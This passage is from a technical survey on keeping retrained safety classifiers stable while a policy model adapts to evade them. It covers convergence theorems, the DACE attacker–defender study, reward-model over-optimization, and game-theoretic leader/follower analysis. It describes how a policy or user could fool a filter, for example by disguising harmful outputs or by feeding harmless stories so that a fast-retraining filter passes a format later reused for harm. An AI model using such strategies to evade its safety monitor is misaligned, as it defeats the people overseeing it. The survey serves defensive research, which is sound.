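When ρ is only slightly above 1, the problem remains tractable. Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the number of parameters and the logarithm of 1/η, if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than about η⁴. They also cite a 2025 result by Diakonikolas that allows an excess proportional to η, but with a running time polynomial in 1/η rather than in its logarithm. With a tolerance η of 0.01, these limits are around 0.00000001 and 0.01, up to constant factors. The boundary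 between tractable and hard therefore lies at an excess proportional to η, and only the constant remains uncertain. Ordinary retraining does worse than either algorithm near this boundary, because it already slows down without limit as ρ approaches 1 from below.

For policy responses more general than the affine one, any method that learns about the loop only by retraining needs exponentially many retrainings in the worst case. This theorem doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about PPAD. It also matters more to developers than the PPAD result, because they rarely have a formula for the policy's response, and each retraining may require them to deploy a classifier and label new outputs.

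The two theorems show that no efficient method works for every loop, but they don't show that a particular safety loop will fail. Their proofs rely on loops built to encode hard problems, and many loops with ρ well above 1 are easy. The one-feature loop with κ = 1.5 has a stable weight that is simple to calculate by hand, and the lending simulation settled at sensitivities far above the proved limit. We have no evidence that language models respond to classifiers in the intricate ways the hard cases require, nor any proof that they don't. Still, the theorems mean that any guarantee of fast convergence above ρ = 1, for retraining or any other update rule, must rely on some special property of the policy's response.

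### Forgetting in language models

When language models are trained against each other, researchers mostly see conditions that could produce a cycle rather than a repeating sequence. Diversity-driven adversarial co-evolution (DACE) is a method for training an attacker and a defender in turn. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with earlier methods of this kind: the attacker concentrates on a few approaches that work, and the defender loses its resistance to approaches the attacker has stopped using. If the attacker later returns to an abandoned approach, the loop can repeat. The defender here is a model that answers prompts, and a fixed safety classifier judges the answers, so the evidence applies to a retrained classifier only by analogy.

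To measure the attacker's range, Yu and colleagues sort its attacks into a grid of 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of wording. They calculate the entropy of the attacker's distribution over the grid, which is 0 if every attack falls in one cell and log 120 if all cells are equally common. They count the attacker as collapsed if its entropy, divided by log 120, is below a chosen threshold.

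For forgetting, they take the attacks that succeeded against the defender at time t₀ and replay them at a later time t:

F(t₀, t) = the average, over those attacks, of (success rate at t − success rate at t₀)

The defender counts as having forgotten if F exceeds a chosen tolerance. This definition would miss the most obvious cycle. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time in round 1, 5% in round 3 after the defender has learned to resist it, and 80% again in round 6. F between rounds 1 and 6 is zero, even though the defender has lost all the resistance it learned. Comparing round 6 with the defender's best earlier result would show a rise of 75 percentage points and reveal the cycle.

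*DACE* addresses each problem with a separate mechanism. The attacker receives a bonus for attacks in rarely used cells, which is largest for the emptiest cell and halved if the attack fails. The defender trains on 32 old attacks for every 64 new ones. The old attacks come from a pool of up to 4,000 that succeeded, and the system records how often each has worked since. It discounts this record by 10% per round because the defender keeps changing. When choosing from the pool, it favours attacks that are probably still dangerous but occasionally rechecks those with little data.

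Yu and colleagues removed the mechanisms one at a time. Without the bonus, the attacker's coverage of the grid fell to 34.7%, but the defender resisted old attacks almost as well as in the full system. Without replay, coverage was 99.1%, but early attacks from the pool succeeded 3.4 times as often as against the full system's defender. A wide range of new attacks therefore did not keep the defender from forgetting old ones. Comparing defenders at the same stage of training also avoids the flaw in F. But the ablation table has only one run per variant, and a ratio of 3.4 could mean a rise from 1% to 3.4% or from 20% to 68%.

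The evidence on collapse depends on the measure. Over the last 15 training steps, the attacker from MAGIC, an earlier method, used 45.8% of the cells and the *DACE* attacker used 88.3%. Their entropies were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.46 out of a possible 4.79. These are equivalent to an even spread over about 29 and 32 cells, so the *DACE* attacker reached many more cells but used most of the additional ones rarely. By Yu and colleagues' definition, either both attackers had collapsed or neither had, unless the threshold falls between 0.71 and 0.72 of the maximum entropy. The *DACE* attacker also labels each of its attacks with a cell itself, whereas the researchers labelled MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

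Tests against four models that the MAGIC attacker had not trained with provide stronger evidence that it had deteriorated. Its average success rate fell from 43.9% at step 150 to 14.3% at step 300, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. The *DACE* attacker's rate rose from 63.5% to 67.7%. These figures also come from single runs.

To look for cycles directly, Yu and colleagues tested attackers from different rounds against defenders from different rounds, as the *FORK* experiment did with guardrails. Every attacker became less successful as the defender advanced, whereas in a cycle some later defender would do worse than its predecessor against an old attacker. No attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time against a defender from a later round, compared with 1.56% to 3.44% against the defender from its own round. The same-round rates amount to only 5 to 11 successes on the benchmark's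 320 prompts, so the test could miss small reversals, but it rules out a large cycle in that run.

These low rates apply only to the attackers used in training. When Yu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter *DACE* defender against an automated attacker not used in its training, 42.8% of the harmful requests succeeded, down from 75% before training. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 79.1% of the time, down from 94.9%.

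## Keeping data from every round and mixing classifiers

A classifier retrained only on the latest round can forget how to detect disguises that the policy has stopped using. In *DACE*, replaying old attacks prevented much of this forgetting. Developers of a safety classifier can go further and train on the labelled outputs of every round so far, which is called pooled retraining here.

In the one-feature loop, where training on the current data alone gives the weight z = 1 − κθ, pooled retraining sets the next weight to the average of all values of z so far. At κ = 1.5, pooling makes an otherwise diverging loop converge to the stable weight of 0.4.

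| Data used | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.625 | Diverges |
| All rounds | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.391 | Tends to 0.4 |

Each new round is a smaller share of the pool than the one before, so later rounds of pooled retraining tend to change the weight less. After n rounds, one more round multiplies the weight's distance from its stable value by 1 − (1 + κ)/(n + 1). Once n is large, this factor lies between 0 and 1, and the distance shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1+κ). The weight therefore converges for every positive κ, but it can swing widely in the early rounds. At κ = 9, its first four values are 1, −3.5, 8.5 and −12.5, and it reaches the stable value of 0.1 in round 10.

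All of this relies on negative feedback, where the policy's response opposes the change in the classifier. If the data instead follow z = 1 + 1.5θ, the pooled weight still grows without limit, though more slowly than with latest-round retraining. If the developers restrict the weight to between −5 and 5, latest-round retraining reaches the upper limit in round 4 and pooled retraining reaches it in round 9. Both then stay there, because at θ = 5 the weight that best fits the data is 8.5. The classifier is stable at this limit but has a loss of 6.1, whereas a weight of −2 would have had no loss.

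### Using only the last few rounds

Training on a growing pool takes more compute every round, so developers may prefer to use only a window of recent rounds. In the one-feature loop with negative feedback, averaging the last m rounds converges exactly when κ is below m. Two rounds are enough for κ = 1.5, though the error then shrinks by only about 13% per round.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* gives a more general result for affine risk minimizers, which retrain on any weighted combination of data from past rounds, with weights that add up to 1. These methods have the same stable classifiers as ordinary retraining, because once the classifier stops changing, every round contributes the same data.

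The theorem measures shifts by the χ² divergence, as Mofakhami and colleagues do. Latest-round retraining then converges if √ε · M/γ is below 1, where M is again the steepest slope of the loss in the prediction and γ is its strong convexity. Averaging the last two rounds raises this limit to 2/√3, or about 1.155, because two successive training sets share one round and only half of the data changes. The proof works for windows of any length, but two rounds give the best limit so far. The comparison also assumes that the constant C is close to 1, which means that no classifier makes any kind of output much rarer, but a safety classifier is supposed to make harmful outputs much rarer.

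The same paper limits how much old data can help. In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, there are loops where no affine risk minimizer can multiply the distance to the stable classifier by less than about ρ/2 per round, compared with ρ for ordinary retraining. In the χ² framework, the corresponding factor is about 0.42 times the one for ordinary retraining. These limits still allow a large improvement when ρ is near 1. At ρ = 0.99, a method that reached ρ/2 would remove 99% of the initial distance in 7 rounds instead of 459, but nobody has shown that such a method exists.

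The researchers also ran a version of Mofakhami and colleagues' lending simulation and measured how much each classifier's loss changed when its own deployment shifted the data. Training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this change, particularly early on. Extending the window further brought diminishing gains, and using half of the history worked about as well as using all of it. The measure shows how quickly the data stop shifting, so a loop that settled on a poor classifier would score just as well.

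### Mixtures that no single classifier beats

Pooled retraining is also useful when no stable classifier exists. In the threshold example, the policy writes only harmful stories while their score is below one half and only harmless ones otherwise, so retraining on only the latest round makes the score alternate between 0 and 1. With pooled data, the score goes 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approaches one half.

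Farina and Perdomo use almost the same example to motivate stable mixtures. Suppose that, after many rounds of retraining, the operators draw one of the pooled scores at random each day. About half of the draws are exactly one half and the others are slightly lower, so the stories are harmful on about half of the days and harmless on the rest. The best fixed score on these data is one half, with a squared loss of 0.25, and the mixture's own loss is about the same. The team therefore has no reason to replace the mixture when it retrains. An equal mixture of 0 and 1, the two scores in the original cycle, would not be stable, because its loss is 1 and a fixed score of one half would have a loss of 0.25 on the same data.

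The stable mixture even has the lowest possible performative risk in this example. But if the filter's blocking threshold is one half, then on half of the days every story is harmful and passes the filter.

In general, a mixture μ is η-stable if, for every fixed classifier θ′,

average of ℓ(z; θ) ≤ average of ℓ(z; θ′) + η, for θ drawn from μ and z drawn from D(θ)

To find such mixtures, Farina and Perdomo use the notion of regret from online learning. If a learner deploys θ₁ to θ_T and sees the outputs z₁ to z_T, its regret is the extra loss compared with the best fixed classifier in hindsight:

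Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ)

A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T on every sequence of data, even if an adversary chooses the data after seeing θₜ. Its average regret, Regret(T)/T, therefore tends to zero. By the theorem, if such a learner is deterministic and the loss is bounded, the uniform mixture over its T classifiers is Regret(T)/T-stable, on average over the random outputs. This holds for any distribution map, even one that is discontinuous and has infinite sensitivity ε.

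### Why the theorem needs no limit on the policy

The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed classifier θ′. In round t, the true gap is how much worse θₜ does than θ′ on average over D(θₜ), and the observed gap is the same difference on the single output zₜ that the learner saw. The observed gaps add up to at most Regret(T) by the definition of regret, so we only need to show that the true and observed gaps have the same expected total.

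Because the learner is deterministic, the data from earlier rounds determine θₜ before zₜ is drawn. Since zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), the true gap minus the observed gap has an expected value of zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds. These differences form a martingale difference sequence. The average true gap is therefore at most Regret(T)/T in expectation. The proof doesn't need ε because it never compares one classifier's data with another's.

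For a single run, the guarantee has an extra error term that shrinks as 1/√T and grows with the number of parameters. For a classifier with 1,000 parameters, losses between −1 and 1, and a grid of 300 values per parameter to cover the permitted range, this term falls below 0.1 only after about 4.6 million outputs.

Pooled retraining is a no-regret learner if the loss is γ-strongly convex. (Online learning calls it follow-the-leader.) If the gradient never exceeds G in length, then

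Regret(T)/T ≤ G²(log T + 1) / (2γT)

For the loss ½(θ − z)², the learner's current weight is the average of the first t − 1 values. When value t arrives, the lowest total loss achievable by any fixed weight rises by 1 − 1/t times the loss the learner just incurred. Regret therefore grows by 1/t of that loss, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most log T + 1.

With G and γ both 1, the bound is 0.23 after 6 rounds, 0.028 after 100 and 0.004 after 1,000. If scores and labels lie between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed 0.5, so the guarantee is weak after six rounds, which is how many Sangfor's guardrail went through.

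Gradient descent with shrinking steps achieves the same rate. It also works for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, though the bound then falls only as 1/√T. These losses include logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, which the convergence theorem for ρ < 1 does not cover. Because the result concerns mixtures, it avoids the PPAD-hardness of finding a single stable classifier.

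### Policies that carry their history

A policy that continues from its last checkpoint has no fixed distribution map. Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to this case by letting the data distribution in round t, Dₜ, depend arbitrarily on every classifier deployed so far. The martingale argument still works because the past and the current classifier together determine Dₜ before the data are drawn. The average loss of the deployed classifiers is then, in expectation, at most Regret(T)/T above that of the best fixed classifier on the same data. The theorem would also cover outside users who remember which wordings worked.

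If the policy depends on earlier rounds as well as the current classifier, the developers can't count on reusing the mixture. Drawing θ₃ again in round 50 would produce the same data as in round 3 if the policy depended only on the current classifier. But a policy with a history may respond to θ₃ quite differently the second time, so the guarantee applies only to the rounds that have already happened, not to replaying them.

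The theorem also holds when new topics arrive regardless of the classifier, but the best fixed classifier becomes a weaker standard of comparison. If users ask about cars this year and gambling the next, that classifier has to handle both topics, and a small one may handle neither well. Low regret then means only that the sequence of deployed classifiers did about as well as this fixed classifier, or better.

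### What low regret is worth to a safety filter

Regret compares the deployed classifiers with a fixed alternative on data the policy produced in response to the deployed ones. It doesn't account for how the policy would have responded to the alternative, so regret can be low even when a much better classifier exists.

The classifier can't separate harmful from harmless stories in the locksmith region, and a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm. The policy writes 90 harmless stories there a day, plus 10 harmful ones on days when the filter passes the region. Suppose the classifier is trained with squared loss and gives the whole region one score s, and the filter flags the region once s reaches one half. On pooled data, s approaches one half and the filter passes the region on 45% of days, because at that share the harmful stories, counted 20 times, weigh as much as the harmless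 ones. An average of 4.5 harmful stories a day get through, and the average daily loss is 45. No fixed score does better on the same data, so this mixture of passing and flagging is stable. But if s had been held at exactly one half, the filter would have flagged the region every day, the policy would have written only harmless stories, and the daily loss would have been 22.5.

If the classifier can give only the two verdicts, without a score, mixing doesn't even produce stability. The best the developers can do is again to pass the region on 45% of days, for an expected loss of 139.5 a day. Always flagging would lose 90 a day on the same data. The theorem doesn't apply because no deterministic learner has low regret with only two options, since the policy can always make the chosen one worse.

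A related problem is that the regret bounds for pooled retraining and gradient descent no longer hold for deep classifiers, because their losses aren't convex in the weights. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that no such guarantee can cover all non-convex losses. The data always sit at z = θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (θ − z)². Every classifier has the maximum loss of 1 on its own data, and for every mixture, some fixed classifier has a loss at least 0.25 lower on the mixture's data. This loss rewards a classifier for being far from its data, so the example doesn't resemble ordinary training.

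Developers can avoid this problem by giving up some flexibility. They can train only a logistic regression on a frozen model's features, or they can keep several trained guard models fixed and learn only the weights for averaging their scores, since squared loss is convex in those weights. With the second option, the benchmark is the best weighted average of those guards, which may be poor if they all miss the same disguises.

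More usefully, low regret can limit the number of successful attacks in adversarial training, where an attacker searches for the classifier's errors. Suppose every round produces one output that the current classifier gets wrong, so its logarithmic loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. If some fixed classifier has an average loss of at most 0.1 on all these attacks, the learner's regret must grow by at least 0.59 per round on average. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than that in the long run, so the attacker must eventually stop succeeding. With gradients of length at most 1 and a parameter range of diameter 10, the bound for gradient descent allows about 640 successful attacks. If the attacker keeps succeeding well past that number, no classifier of this type can achieve an average loss of 0.1 or less on all the attacks, and the developers need a larger model or better features.

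### Whether the policy sees the draw

The theorem assumes that the data respond to the particular classifier drawn from the mixture. In Farina and Perdomo's example, a school department draws a model at random to predict which students will drop out, and each student responds to that model's prediction. A safety team would satisfy the assumption if it drew one classifier per round and trained the policy against it. If it instead drew a new classifier for every output during training, the policy would learn to lower its average score over the mixture, and the theorem would no longer apply.

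This mismatch may help the developers. In the example of the filter with only two verdicts, suppose the policy can't tell in advance which verdict it will get, and the number of harmful stories it writes each day falls linearly from 10 to 0 as the chance of flagging rises from 0 to 1. Flagging 55% of the time is then stable, because the policy writes 4.5 harmful stories a day, and at that number always flagging and always passing both have a loss of 90. The filter passes 45% of those stories, or about 2 a day. Hiding the draw from the policy therefore makes a stable mixture possible, which it wasn't when the policy could see the draw, and lets fewer harmful stories through than the graded score did.

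Outside users can undo this advantage by trying again. If a classifier is drawn at random for each request and a harmful story passes 45% of the time, at least one of five attempts will succeed with 95% probability. Operators could instead draw one classifier for each user and keep it, but a persistent user would then learn which one they face and adapt to it.

### Fewer deployments

Each step of a no-regret learner requires a new deployment and perhaps a new policy training run. The second paper by Farina and Perdomo, from September 2026, therefore counts deployments separately from labelled outputs. For convex losses and any distribution map, its method finds an η-stable mixture in about d · log(1/η) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. The number of labelled outputs needed per deployment is proportional to 1/η², or to 1/η if the loss is strongly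 convex.

The method keeps a region of candidate classifiers and repeatedly cuts it. In each round, it deploys a classifier from the middle of the region, labels a batch of outputs and estimates the gradient of the loss on them. It then discards the side of the region where the gradient indicates that the loss would be higher. Once the region is tiny, any alternative classifier has at least one deployed classifier that it can't beat by more than a small margin on data from that classifier's deployment. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that there is a mixture of the deployed classifiers that no alternative beats by more than that margin. The mixture's weights can be calculated from the recorded gradients without further deployments.

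How much this saves depends on d, the number of parameters. If all constants are 1, the new method needs about 70 deployments to train a classifier with 10 parameters to a tolerance of 0.001, while the bound for pooled retraining with a strongly convex loss is about 4,700. With 1,000 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the new method needs about 4,600 deployments and pooled retraining about 340, because the pooled bound doesn't depend on d. For a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, d · log(1/η) would be in the billions, even if its loss were convex.

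Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better for all convex losses when the tolerance is small compared with 1/d. In the worst case, any method, even a randomized one, needs at least on the order of min(d · log(1/η), 1/η²) deployments. The proof uses losses that are linear in θ, so the bound doesn't contradict the better rate of pooled retraining for strongly convex losses.

Some teams won't want to draw classifiers at random, since two users with the same request could get different verdicts. If ρ is at most 1, they can average the parameters of the classifiers in the mixture and deploy the averaged classifier. Farina and Perdomo prove that it is also η-stable, provided the mixture meets a slightly stronger condition, which their method can ensure with large enough batches. The proof covers ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining may alternate forever. It fails when ρ is above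 1, and the team may then have to keep the mixture.

### Pooling and restarts in practice

In the closest test of these ideas on language models, Wolf and colleagues ran four-round experiments with reward models. They compared three ways of choosing the training data: the latest round only, all rounds pooled, and a sample from all rounds no larger than a single round. Each round added the gold model's preferences on answers to 1,000 prompts, and every new reward model started from the same base model. The policy had 410 million parameters. The researchers ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

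Pooling worked best, with clearly higher scores from the gold model when the policy's KL divergence from its reference was between 50 and 200. Beyond about 200, the first-round policy's gold scores collapsed below zero because it exploited errors in its reward model. By round four, policies under all three methods kept positive scores even at those divergences.

By round four, the pooled reward model had also seen about four times as many comparisons. Sampling from all rounds without increasing the total number of comparisons did only slightly better than using the latest round, so most of the benefit probably came from having more data rather than from remembering old policies. This fits the theory only loosely, because pooled retraining has low regret when each new round counts for less, and that is also true of the sampled sets, which draw equally on all rounds.

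Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models themselves. They trained the policy against the average score of all reward models so far, against the lowest score, or against one model with averaged weights. Using the average score means training the policy against the whole mixture. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores did not significantly improve on using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or the lowest score worked markedly better, and both methods came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Developers who can't retrain on a growing pool of data could use such an ensemble, but they would have to run every past model during policy training.

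The starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the reference policy each round gave the most reliable results. Policies that continued from their last state over-optimized again in round two, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in rounds three and four. Policies trained with the same data sampling but restarted each round kept improving. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady gains, but it didn't catch up with restarting within four rounds and couldn't recover the worst runs. These failures are compatible with the history-dependent theorem, which limits the regret of the reward model's predictions, because a reward model can accurately predict preferences between two bad answers.

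Most methods improved more slowly after three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimization after four. Improvement may have slowed because the loop was converging, or because a reward model of this size had learned what it could from the gold model. Wolf and colleagues didn't report how much successive reward models differed on a fixed set of answers, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

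## Two learners and the order in which they move

In practice the policy is also a learner, although a distribution map represents it as a fixed rule that turns each classifier into data. The policy takes thousands of small training steps, and developers decide how often to update the classifier during those steps. In game-theoretic models of two learners with different aims, this choice can change where the loop ends up.

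### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

Let C(π, θ) be classifier θ's average loss on the outputs of policy π, and let U(π, θ) be the policy's average reward after the harm and KL penalties. In this notation, a Nash equilibrium is a pair (π*, θ*) for which

π* maximizes U(π, θ*) over all π
θ* minimizes C(π*, θ) over all θ

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) gives its best response. If the classifier leads, it minimizes C(π_θ, θ), where π_θ is the policy that maximizes U against θ. This minimization accounts for how π_θ changes with θ.

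When the policy is at its optimum, a performatively stable classifier is a best response to the policy π_θ that it induces, so the two form a Nash equilibrium. A performatively optimal classifier solves the leader's problem. Anagnostides and colleagues state both correspondences, which are exact here because the KL penalty gives the policy only one best response to each classifier.

The leader's advantage is the gap in loss between the two, which for the coin that responds to its forecaster was 0.179 against 0.170.

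### Update frequency decides who leads

Most work on strategic classification assumes that the classifier leads and that people respond to it at once. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, drop this assumption and let both sides learn. In each epoch, the slower side updates once and the faster side updates many times, so the faster side has time to come close to its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore sees the results of its choices only after the other has adapted, which puts it in the position of a leader.

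Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing whatever passes it, and the filter leads. If the operators retrain it every couple of hours while spammers revise their emails once a week, an email's success depends on the retrained filter. The spammers then do best by sending emails that cause the filter to be retrained in their favour, so they lead.

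Moving slowly isn't enough to reach the leader's equilibrium. In the theorem for a slow classifier, the developers deploy a randomly perturbed version, wait for the policy to adapt, and measure the loss. They then move the parameters away from the perturbation in proportion to that loss. If the perturbations are small, these moves on average follow the slope of the performative risk downward. If that risk is also convex, its average excess over the lowest possible value falls as √d/T^(1/4) after T epochs, where d is the number of parameters. With all constants set to 1, a classifier with ten parameters needs a million epochs to get the excess below 0.1, and each epoch includes a policy training run.

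The policy also has to adapt nearly fully within each epoch, or its remaining error has to shrink over time. Zrnic and colleagues prove that epochs of fixed length can be enough if the other learner follows gradient descent on a sufficiently curved objective and continues from where it stopped. If it restarts from an arbitrary point each time, the error recurs in every epoch. Wolf and colleagues got their best experimental results by restarting the policy, so a team that wants to lead may have to choose between the benefits of restarting and of continuing, or train each restarted policy for longer.

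### When following is better

In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, following is never worse than leading, because the follower chooses after seeing the leader's choice. Safety loops are rarely zero-sum, since the policy also earns reward for pleasing users, but Zrnic and colleagues found that following can be better in ordinary learning problems too.

In one of these, a linear regression predicts an outcome from several features, and people raise their predicted outcome by shifting their features by up to a distance B. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1 and B is 2. If the model leads, people shift by the full 2. The best model shrinks its weights to compensate, its loss exceeds the unavoidable noise by 0.4, and people gain 0.4 in predicted outcome. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the retrained model rely less on the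 features. The model's excess loss is then 0.25 and people gain 0.5, so both sides do better.

Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression when only one class disguises itself, which is closer to the case of a policy that disguises harmful outputs. Neither side does worse when the disguisers lead. In their simulation with B = 2, both sides did strictly better with the disguisers leading when the disguised class made up 50% or 90% of the examples, and the order made no difference when it made up 10%. Most outputs that reach a safety filter are harmless, so its developers may gain little from having the filter follow. They also wouldn't count the disguisers' gain as a benefit, because it means better scores for harmful outputs.

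### A classifier frozen for a whole policy run

Suppose the developers of the car assistant freeze the classifier, train the policy for 6,000 steps, and then retrain the classifier on the results. Ordinary retraining minimizes the loss on outputs the policy has already produced, so the new classifier is a best response to the old policy and doesn't account for how the policy will respond to it. The classifier therefore doesn't lead, even though it is the slower side. Each side responds to the other's last move, and if the process settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium.

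The slope of the performative risk shows what retraining leaves out. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, split it into two parts:

slope of the performative risk = P + Q

P is the change in loss when the classifier changes and the data stay fixed. Q is the change in loss caused by the data shifting. Retraining stops where P is zero, but the optimum is where P + Q is zero. At the coin's stable forecast, θ = 0.267, P is zero and Q is −0.133. Raising θ slightly would therefore lower the loss, but the current data contain no information about Q.

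To gain the leader's advantage, the developers would have to compare classifiers by their loss after the policy has adapted to each one. They could do this with the perturbation method above, or by using the formula for the optimal policy to predict its response. Training the policy for longer before ordinary retraining only brings the loop closer to repeated risk minimization, with the same threshold at ρ = 1.

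### A classifier updated at every policy step

If the developers instead update the classifier after every policy step, the size of each update determines which side is faster. One small classifier step for each policy step makes the two sides equally fast. The theorems by Zrnic and colleagues require a clear gap between the speeds, so they don't apply to this case. If the developers retrain the classifier fully after each policy step, the classifier is the faster side and the policy can lead.

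In the one-feature loop, suppose the policy chooses z, the weight that the data justify for bluntness, to minimize κθz + ½(1 − z)². The first term penalizes blunt answers and the second penalizes disguising them. The best response is z = 1 − κθ, as before. When κ = 1.5 and full policy runs alternate with full retraining, the loop diverges from the stable weight of 0.4.

If the policy takes gradient steps of size 0.2 and the classifier is retrained to θ = z after each one, z goes from 1 to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and approaches 0.4. The small steps remove the overshoot. But the policy ends at the Nash equilibrium and gains nothing from leading, because each step is computed with the current classifier held fixed.

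A policy that anticipated the retraining would substitute θ = z into its cost and choose z = 0.25. It would disguise its answers more so that the classifier learned to give bluntness less weight, and its cost would fall from 0.42 to 0.375. The classifier's loss is zero in both cases because it measures only how well the weight fits the data, so it doesn't show that bluntness has become a weaker sign of harm.

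Standard policy training wouldn't find this strategy unless the reward for an action arrived after the classifier's update. Outside users could find it by trial and error. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then return. Similarly, users might send a fast-retraining filter many harmless locksmith stories until it learned to pass them, and then use the same format for harmful ones.

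### Several classifiers facing the same users

Most companies have their own filters, and users reuse a disguise that worked on one service when they move to the next. Narang and colleagues study this situation with n players. Player i has parameters θᵢ and a loss with smoothness βᵢ and strong convexity γᵢ. Its data come from a distribution Dᵢ that depends on all players' parameters. The sensitivity εᵢ is the most that Dᵢ can move per unit change in the combined parameters. A set of classifiers is a performatively stable equilibrium if each minimizes its loss on the data that they jointly induce.

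If each player's loss depends directly only on its own parameters, and

√[(β₁ε₁/γ₁)² + … + (βₙεₙ/γₙ)²] < 1

then exactly one performatively stable equilibrium exists, and simultaneous retraining by all players converges to it. Each round multiplies the distance by at most the number on the left. The proof resembles the one for a single classifier. A change in the combined parameters moves player i's retrained classifier by at most βᵢεᵢ/γᵢ times that change, and the squares of the players' movements add up to the square of the total.

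Suppose two companies each retrain a one-feature filter, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and z = 1 − 0.6(θ₁ + θ₂). With only one filter in use, κ would be 0.6 and retraining would converge. With two, each εᵢ is 0.6 · √2 and the left side of the inequality is 1.2. Starting from 0, both weights move to 1, −0.2, 1.24 and then −0.49, and they continue to diverge. A company could therefore test its filter alone, find that retraining converges, and still see it diverge once a competitor starts retraining on the same users.

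The condition is hard to check because developers rarely know β or ε. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replace both with one quantity, ε̂ᵢ, the largest change in the average gradient of player i's loss per unit change in the deployed parameters. Retraining converges if the game's strong monotonicity exceeds √(ε̂₁² + … + ε̂ₙ²). Strong monotonicity is the multiplayer equivalent of γ, and for separate losses it follows from strong convexity. Their algorithm estimates ε̂ᵢ from past rounds and adjusts the losses until the condition holds. In three simulated games, about prediction, oil production and ride prices, it reached lower losses and converged faster than five earlier methods.

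"Arbitrary" in the title means that nobody has to know the map's formula. The map must still have a finite ε̂ᵢ, so it can't jump at a threshold if the jump changes the gradient. An estimate of ε̂ᵢ from past rounds can also be too low, because it covers only the classifiers the developers have tried. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that stronger regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria, so the loop may settle on a classifier that nobody wants.

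Farina and Perdomo remove the sensitivity condition for many players, as they did for one. If every player runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm and the losses are bounded, the uniform mixture over the T joint rounds is stable in expectation, with a tolerance equal to the largest average regret of any player. This holds for any number of players and any strength of influence. In the example with two companies, when both use pooled retraining, the weights start at 0, 1, 0.4 and 0.44 and tend to 0.455.

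The mixture consists of whole rounds, each with all the classifiers in use at the time. If one company uses its classifier from round 12 while its competitor uses the one from round 30, users face a combination that may never have occurred, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Reusing the mixture would require the companies to coordinate, which seems unlikely.

### Whether the policy can be one of the players

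These theorems are of little use for the original loop with the policy as player 2, because their players predict on data, whereas a policy produces the data. If we leave the KL penalty aside, the policy's parameters affect how often an output appears but not the reward it gets, so in the split into P and Q, P is always zero for the policy. Every policy would therefore count as stable, even one that earns almost no reward. The convergence theorem wouldn't apply, because the strong convexity γ would be zero. The no-regret theorem would hold trivially, because a fixed set of outputs gives every policy the same total reward.

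The developers could restore the missing dependence by drawing all outputs from the reference policy and weighting each one by π/π_ref, so that the policy's probabilities enter both sides' losses directly. The data distribution then stays fixed, and the version of the theorem for losses that depend on all players' parameters applies if the game is strongly monotone. But in that version, each round of retraining means finding the Nash equilibrium of the game with the data held fixed. Since the data here never change, that equilibrium already solves the full game, and the theorem gives convergence in one round only by assuming that the round solves it.

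Narang and colleagues include the people who respond to the classifiers in the distributions Dᵢ, and leave modeling both layers at once to future work. Their results therefore cover several classifiers facing a policy that responds to them in a fixed way. The single-learner no-regret theorem covers a classifier facing any learning policy, but guarantees nothing about the policy. Results about both sides have to come from games in which each side's actions directly affect the other's payoff.

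### Circling in matching pennies

The simplest such game is matching pennies. Suppose the policy has two disguises, stories and role-play, and the classifier can look for only one at a time. The policy chooses stories with probability x, and the classifier looks for stories with probability y. A harmful answer gets caught when the two match, which has probability

½ + 2(x − ½)(y − ½)

The classifier is trained to raise the probability of catching a harmful answer, and the policy is trained to lower it. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = ½, where the classifier catches half of the harmful answers.

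If both sides follow their gradients in very small steps, x falls whenever y is above ½, and y rises whenever x is above ½. The pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium without getting closer to it. The policy shifts to role-play, the classifier follows, the policy shifts back to stories, and the classifier follows again. On a circle of radius 0.4, the share caught swings between 34% and 66%.

The time averages of x and y nevertheless approach ½. x changes at a rate of −2(y − ½), so over a period of length T, the average of y − ½ is the total fall in x divided by 2T. Since x can't change by more than 1, this average tends to zero as T grows. The same argument works for x. A team that looked only at long-run averages would therefore wrongly think the game had settled.

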